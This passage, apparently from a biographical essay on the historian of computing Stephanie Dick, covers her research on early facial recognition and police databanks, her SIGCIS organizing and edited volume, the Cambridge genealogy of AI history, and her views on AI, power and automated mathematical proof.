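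Dick said that Bledsoe's algorithm played a central role in the "vision" of NYSIIS. According to Taylor, the agency recruited Bledsoe to solve its "mug-file problem", but his algorithm ended up helping to standardize photographs for computer filing and did not detect faces automatically. Facial recognition was thus more important to the agency's plans than to everyday police work. The databank's ordinary records did not depend on it. *NYSIIS (New York State Identification and Intelligence System) Summary Case History* (1971), in the NCJRS Virtual Library, shows that by 1971 these records included criminal histories, the outcomes of cases, wanted people and Social Security information. A history of the databank's effects on people would have to give them at least as much attention as facial recognition.

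Gaps in the evidence also limit what a historian can establish about the project. The magazine article *The Secret History of Facial Recognition* describes how the record of Bledsoe's part in it was nearly lost. In 1995, when he was terminally ill, he had his son burn the contents of two locked filing cabinets, including papers marked "Classified". The CIA has refused to confirm or deny that it holds related records. The surviving papers are good evidence of how the program worked but may be poor evidence of what its funders wanted it for.

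Dick's chapter "The Standard Head" came out in 2025 in *Just Code*, a book that the Charles Babbage Institute, a centre for the history of computing, has made free to read. It shares its title with her 2018 talk. Taylor cites the chapter on how Bledsoe turned measurements into a "coded definition" of a face, and on how his simplifications reached law enforcement along with the algorithm, so it clearly belongs to this research. Yost and Con Díaz placed it first in a part of the book on how code takes on social values, assumptions and biases. By 2023 the policing project had become smaller, and Dick expected it to produce two or three journal articles on NYSIIS rather than the book she had planned at Penn.

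### SIGCIS and *Abstractions and Embodiments*

When Simon Fraser University asked Dick in 2023 about her proudest achievement, she named organizing conferences rather than her own research. She had spent five years helping to run the annual meeting of SIGCIS, the Special Interest Group for Computing, Information and Society. SIGCIS is part of the Society for the History of Technology, the largest professional organization in that field. According to her CV, she was on the committee for the Philadelphia meeting in 2017, the year she arrived at Penn.

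SIGCIS had previously held a workshop on the last day of the society's conference. Dick recalled it as small and technical, with little diversity of background or perspective. Laine Nooney, a professor at New York University, asked to take it over and invited Dick to join. They chose themes and keynote speakers to attract people who had not felt the meeting was for them, while still including the older kind of scholarship. As an organizer, Dick is not a neutral judge, but she considers the result one of the most inclusive communities in the study of computing.

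She gave two reasons for her pride. Universities, she said, encourage competition and a sense that jobs and money are scarce, which makes it easy to celebrate prizes and prestigious publications. The conference had also taught her that scholars can build the community they want instead of accepting the one they find.

In August 2022, Johns Hopkins University Press published *Abstractions and Embodiments: New Histories of Computing and Society*, which Dick edited with the historian Janet Abbate. The book brought together many SIGCIS scholars. An abstraction leaves out detail so that one description can cover many cases, as when a program treats a face as 22 numbers. Embodiment refers to the bodies and physical things involved in computing, including the people who build and use machines. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *Abbate and Dick’s Abstractions and Embodiments in our JHUP Computing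 and Culture*, Jeffrey Yost, who co-edits the book's series, related the two ideas to the old division between mind and body.

The book has ten chapters on abstraction and ten on embodiment. Those on abstraction include a study of patents for software that classifies people by race and ethnicity. Those on embodiment begin with Lisa Nakamura's article on the Navajo women who manufactured early computer components, and include one on the computer as a prosthesis. The two halves overlap, since software that classifies people by race turns bodies into abstract categories. Yost called the collection "field-transforming", but he is one of its series editors. The list of chapters is better evidence of change in the field, as it suggests that the SIGCIS community had come to include scholars of race, gender and disability alongside historians of hardware and software.

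## Simon Fraser University and public views on AI

Dick moved to Simon Fraser University's School of Communication around autumn 2021. She was still an assistant professor in spring 2026, according to the biography in the Fields Institute's *Keyfitz Lecture in Mathematics and the Social Sciences*. By then she was also advising organizations on AI and serving on three editorial boards.

The field of communication attracted Dick because its scholars often do research in groups. She told Simon Fraser University in 2023 that historians of science mostly write alone and that she wanted to collaborate more. Her new colleagues tend to study current technology, so a historian stands out among them. "Well… in the 90s…" was the phrase Dick had used most, according to Rebekah Overdorf, a professor at the University of Lausanne, who made the remark at a workshop dinner in January 2023.

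The workshop was part of the Data Fluencies Project, led by Wendy Chun, a new media scholar at Simon Fraser. Simon Fraser University (2022) announced more than $6 million from the Mellon Foundation for three years of work on misinformation and disinformation. The American Social Science Research Council (SSRC) says the project combines the interpretive methods of the arts and humanities with critical work in the social and data sciences.

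Dick is a co-investigator on the part called "Experimental Algorithmic Futures". Its first workshop was about new ways to train and validate machine learning systems. Developers usually train a program on some past records and test it on others. If a company has seldom hired women, a program that learns from its decisions and rejects most women will get a high score, because it repeats the pattern in the remaining records. Anyone who wants to change the company's hiring would have to test the program another way. The grant also supports Dick's research on early police databanks in Canada, according to her faculty page at Simon Fraser University.

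Dick's new research program is called "Ritual and Algorithm". An algorithm is a set of rules for carrying out a task step by step, and many rituals also consist of rules. Dick pointed out that Byzantine monks planned their days to the minute in pursuit of spiritual awakening, while other people who follow strict rules feel that they are turning into machines. She wants to know how to tell these two kinds of rule-following apart when they look so similar from outside. Her examples include AI-driven horoscopes, witchcraft on social media and the debate over whether evolution by natural selection is an algorithm.

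The program also includes a historical argument. Dick said that mathematics in the early modern period was a religious undertaking that aimed more at wisdom and knowledge of God than at producing certain results. Enlightenment thinkers later tried to keep emotion and spirituality out of knowledge, and colonial anthropologists cited other peoples' "superstitions" as evidence of European superiority. Her description of early modern mathematics is too broad, because surveyors, gunners and merchants used mathematics for practical purposes. One of Dick's own first publications is about surveying instruments from that period.

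A related project, the "Beyond Knowledge" tarot deck, assigns a way of knowing to each card. Deduction and objectivity belong to the suit of swords, and craft and bodily skill to the suit of coins. Dick recruited about twenty scholars to write short essays for the guidebook. She hoped the deck would help people see that knowing involves more than reason, emotion and intuition.

Her teaching is also hands-on. In "The Information Age", students act as nineteenth-century human computers and work through calculations together using only addition. In "Living with Algorithms", they study a different system each week, from dating apps to policing software, and ask how it works and how it harms the people who live with it.

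### The Cambridge seminar and the case against a founding date

Dick helped organize a Mellon Sawyer Seminar at Cambridge, a program of reading groups, training sessions and public events on the history of AI. The University of Cambridge's *Histories of Artificial Intelligence* lists Syed Mustafa Ali, Sarah Dillon, Matthew Jones, Jonnie Penn and Richard Staley among the other organizers. The seminar led to a 2023 issue of the journal *BJHS Themes* titled "Histories of Artificial Intelligence: A Genealogy of Power". Dick and these five scholars co-wrote its opening essay, *An introduction to the history of AI*.

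The six authors reject two popular starting dates for AI: 1950, when Turing published his paper on thinking machines, and 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. They use "genealogy" in the French philosopher Michel Foucault's sense, which means tracing something to many entangled origins instead of one founding event, and explaining how it came to seem unified.

Programs like the Logic Theorist, expert systems and machine learning have little in common as methods, and no single invention in the 1950s explains why people call them all AI. The authors argue that what they share is management, meaning the control of people and resources by administrative methods. They place AI in a "Management Age" that began in the 1500s.

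Research on the Soviet Union provides good evidence that what counts as AI varies from place to place. Soviet philosophy discouraged strong claims that machines could match human intelligence, so researchers there worked on dividing tasks between people and machines. In the 1970s they called this AI. Americans mostly called similar work "human–computer interaction" and treated it as a separate field.

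The evidence for continuity with older forms of management is uneven, and is strongest where a technique passed directly from one use to another. In the 1920s the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis studied measurements of people's bodies, and programmers still sort data with the "Mahalanobis distance" that came out of his work. The distance gives more weight to differences in measurements that normally vary little. If heights typically vary by 7 centimetres and head widths by half a centimetre, a head 2 centimetres wider than average is more unusual than a person 14 centimetres taller than average.

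Penn's article in the same issue relies on an analogy between AI research and colonization. Colonizers claimed land under the doctrine of *terra nullius*, which treated it as belonging to no one, and Penn suggests that AI researchers have likewise treated the mind as unclaimed territory to own and organize. The analogy may help a historian notice who loses when a company turns human skills into software, but it doesn't show that AI researchers took their ideas from colonial law.

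A defender of the Dartmouth date could reply that the workshop gave a group of researchers a name and a common purpose, which is good reason to begin a history of the profession there. The six authors acknowledge that the period mattered, calling AI "clearly a product of the Cold War". But their own starting point places AI in a five-century history of management that also includes bookkeeping and railway timetables, so they still have to explain what is distinctive about AI.

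In the same issue, Sarah T. Hamid argues that historians of computing often treat violence and oppression as exceptions or misuses, but that people developed central technologies to solve problems of control in places such as plantations and prisons.

### The February 2025 interview

In a February 2025 interview with Simon Fraser University, Dick called AI "very conservative" despite its makers' talk of innovation, because it gives more wealth and power to people who already have both, mainly white male technologists. She named Meta, Alphabet, X and Microsoft as companies that had gathered more data than most nations could hope to. She compared this to European colonialism, with resources and labour from around the world enriching a small elite.

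Two examples in *An introduction to the history of AI* complicate the idea that this power is mainly Western. India's Aadhaar, launched in 2010 to identify people by bodily features, is the largest biometric system in the world. In 2018 the Chinese government showed that it could link facial recognition to citizens' records and prosecute jaywalkers. These systems gave power to Asian states rather than American companies. But Sananda Sahoo's article in the issue traces Aadhaar's background to biometric research in India under British rule, so Dick's comparison with colonialism may apply there too.

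Some developers let anyone download their models, but this spreads the ability to use AI more than the money or control. Large companies still choose the training data and pay for the computers, and running the biggest models requires expensive hardware. Dick's claim about wealth is therefore better supported than her claim about the West.

When the interviewer asked about AI's "hidden labour", Dick talked mostly about writers and artists. Silicon Valley had presented the early internet as a commons, she said, and companies then used it as raw material for AI. She cited reporting that Meta had trained its models on pirated books and other copyrighted works with the approval of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Mathematicians have made a similar complaint. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) says that models often fail to cite the human work they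 draw on, and that developers have exploited licences written without AI in mind.

The joint introduction gives more attention to people who label data, moderate content and mine minerals. These workers are in a different position from the writers. A novelist whose book ends up in a training set wrote it for another purpose and may want a licence fee or the right to refuse, while a data labeller did the work for AI and is more likely to want better pay and conditions. AI depends on both kinds of work, and its users rarely see either, but a copyright law that helped the novelist would do little for the labeller.

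Dick's third claim concerns cognitive injustice, the term she and her co-editors use for the harm when narrow definitions of intelligence devalue other ways of reasoning. For centuries, she said, many white Europeans had declared people of colour, especially those they enslaved or colonized, incapable of right reasoning. Yet in the 1940s and 1950s, people quickly attributed intelligence to computers. The contrast is good evidence that prejudice affected whom people called intelligent.

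It is weaker evidence that AI is narrowing the idea of intelligence now. Two articles in the issue Dick co-edited also complicate the history by showing that at least some people in the field resisted a narrow definition from the start. Aaron Mendon-Plasek describes researchers in the early 1950s who wanted learning machines to interpret data in ways that might surprise or challenge people. Ekaterina Babintseva writes about the Soviet psychologist Veniamin Pushkin, who recorded chess players' eye movements and found that Newell and Simon's tidy decision trees had little in common with people's messy thinking.

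Dick also said that AI strengthens managers against workers, because it turns knowledge from something people have into a product that companies own. Sam Schirvar's article on Xerox offers an early example. The company's researchers studied how secretaries, whom they considered "naive" users, did their skilled routine work. The secretaries' skill helped create a new field of research, but its products weren't meant to empower them. By the early 1980s, companies were marketing personal computers mainly to an imagined manager, implicitly a man.

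Her statement that generative AI "has no access to the world", only to partial data that people give it, is no longer literally true, because models now work as agents on live systems. In *How Do We Talk about LLMs?*, the historian Clifford (2026) describes replacing a research essay with an online map project, thinking that students would learn something from making the map even if they used AI. Two years later, a student could have an agent operate a web browser and build the whole map. Such an agent reads current pages and receives the result of each click, so it can correct mistakes that its training data would never have revealed.

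Dick's larger point, that people need expertise to judge what AI produces, holds even when AI has access to live systems. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that AI tools can produce incorrect arguments that are difficult to distinguish from correct proofs. A proof depends on logic rather than on facts about the outside world, so lack of access to the world can't explain these errors. It is at best part of the reason people still need expertise.

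Dick also feared that governments and universities were using the promise of AI to help justify underfunding schools and higher education. She argued for more funding, because AI "will only serve us to the degree that we are educating ourselves". She warned that without more investment in human learning, the spread of AI would come with "collective deskilling".

The map assignment shows how this could happen, since a student who leaves the work to an agent gets no practice. Clifford has changed the course again but still worries about the loss of the traditional essay. The working group for the Leiden Declaration feared a similar loss among researchers, writing that automation might permanently destroy broader understanding of mathematics. Neither Clifford nor the working group measured any loss of skill. As a safeguard, the group proposed that mathematical organizations could require human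 descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools produce. Someone would then have to understand each proof well enough to explain it.

Dick's "only" is too strong. A correct diagnosis or a working program can help someone who could not have produced or checked it. Education matters more when the answer is hard to check or when someone has to decide what to ask for.

Dick said little about regulation. At a 2024 public dialogue in British Columbia that she hosted with Daniel Barcay, Fergus Linley-Mota presented a survey of local residents. Most wanted governments to regulate AI but had little trust in either government or industry to do it, while 51 per cent trusted universities and academics. Dick was "heartened" by that figure and added that people first have to settle who decides what is good for society. She proposed no rules and did not discuss catastrophic risks from AI.

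### Lectures to mathematicians

Dick has continued to lecture on her research on automated proof. In April 2024 she gave a talk at Princeton about mathematics, Marxism and the mind, focusing on the competing definitions of "reasoning" in early attempts to automate it, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *History of Science Lecture with Stephanie Dick* (2024).

On 19 September 2025, Dick gave a public lecture in Leiden, in the Netherlands, at the end of a week-long workshop on machines and mathematical research. The other speakers were Thomas Hubert, who led the development of Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof, and the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh. The organizers posted a recording online. Breman (2025), in *Workshop "Mechanization and mathematical research"*, reports that Dick contrasted Newell and Simon's abstract model of reasoning with Wang's view that computers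 should be part of "messy reality". She connected the abstraction to the military setting at RAND, where planners could not know what political or geographical conditions they would face.

Dick told the audience that mathematicians' work had changed over the centuries and would probably change again without disappearing. When the chair asked the speakers for a hopeful message, Dick said she would love mathematics to return to older philosophical questions and that AI might make this possible. The following spring, mathematicians and AI researchers at a Stanford symposium reached a compatible view. According to The Stanford Daily's *'Like space aliens landing'* (2026), they roughly agreed that choosing concepts, understanding why a proof works and deciding which questions matter remained human tasks.

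Dick gave two more talks to mathematicians in May 2026. The first was a colloquium in Seattle on 1 May, which the University of Washington (2026) announced without a title. The second was the Keyfitz Lecture, an annual event for mathematical and social scientists at the Fields Institute in Toronto. The institute advertised it for "Wednesday, May 7", but 7 May was a Thursday. The weekday was probably the mistake, since the institute's *Past Special and Public Lectures* also gives 7 May. The institute planned a recording for *Ideas*, a Canadian Broadcasting Corporation program, but there was no sign of a broadcast by early December 2026.

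In the lecture, Dick returned to QED, the 1990s plan to put all of mathematics into one computer-checked system. In her abstract for the Fields Institute's *Mathematical Universalism and its Discontents*, she described the dream of a universal language of proof as a response to social and institutional pressures as well as mathematical ones. Designers of such a system have to decide whom or what to trust, who does the work and who has authority over the result. She wrote that bringing all mathematics under one formal order "has never yet been achieved".

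AI has begun to remove one obstacle to such a system, the labour of translating proofs into a language that a computer can check. Breman reports that Albert Jiang described a method at the Leiden workshop that turns an ordinary proof into a sketch of a formal one. The mathematician Emily Riehl, Breman also reports, expected automatic translation to change mathematicians' daily work drastically. AlphaProof already works with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. But a translation can be wrong. If the formal version of a theorem about all whole numbers accidentally covers only the even ones, the computer will accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

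Dick's claim that standards of proof vary still holds even with faster translation. A computer can establish that a theorem follows from certain starting assumptions, which gives anyone who accepts those assumptions an excellent reason to accept the theorem, whatever their culture or politics. But it can't make a mathematician who rejects some of the assumptions adopt them.

Computer checking also changes the question of trust that Dick raised, because when a company publishes a proof in Lean, other people can check it without relying on the company's word. They still have no say in which problems its models work on next. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that technology companies' involvement could lead mathematicians to favour questions that suit automation over those that experts consider important. It also calls for public oversight of the AI industry.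 The declaration grew out of the workshop where Dick had spoken, but she was not in the group that wrote it, so its demands for regulation are not evidence of her views.
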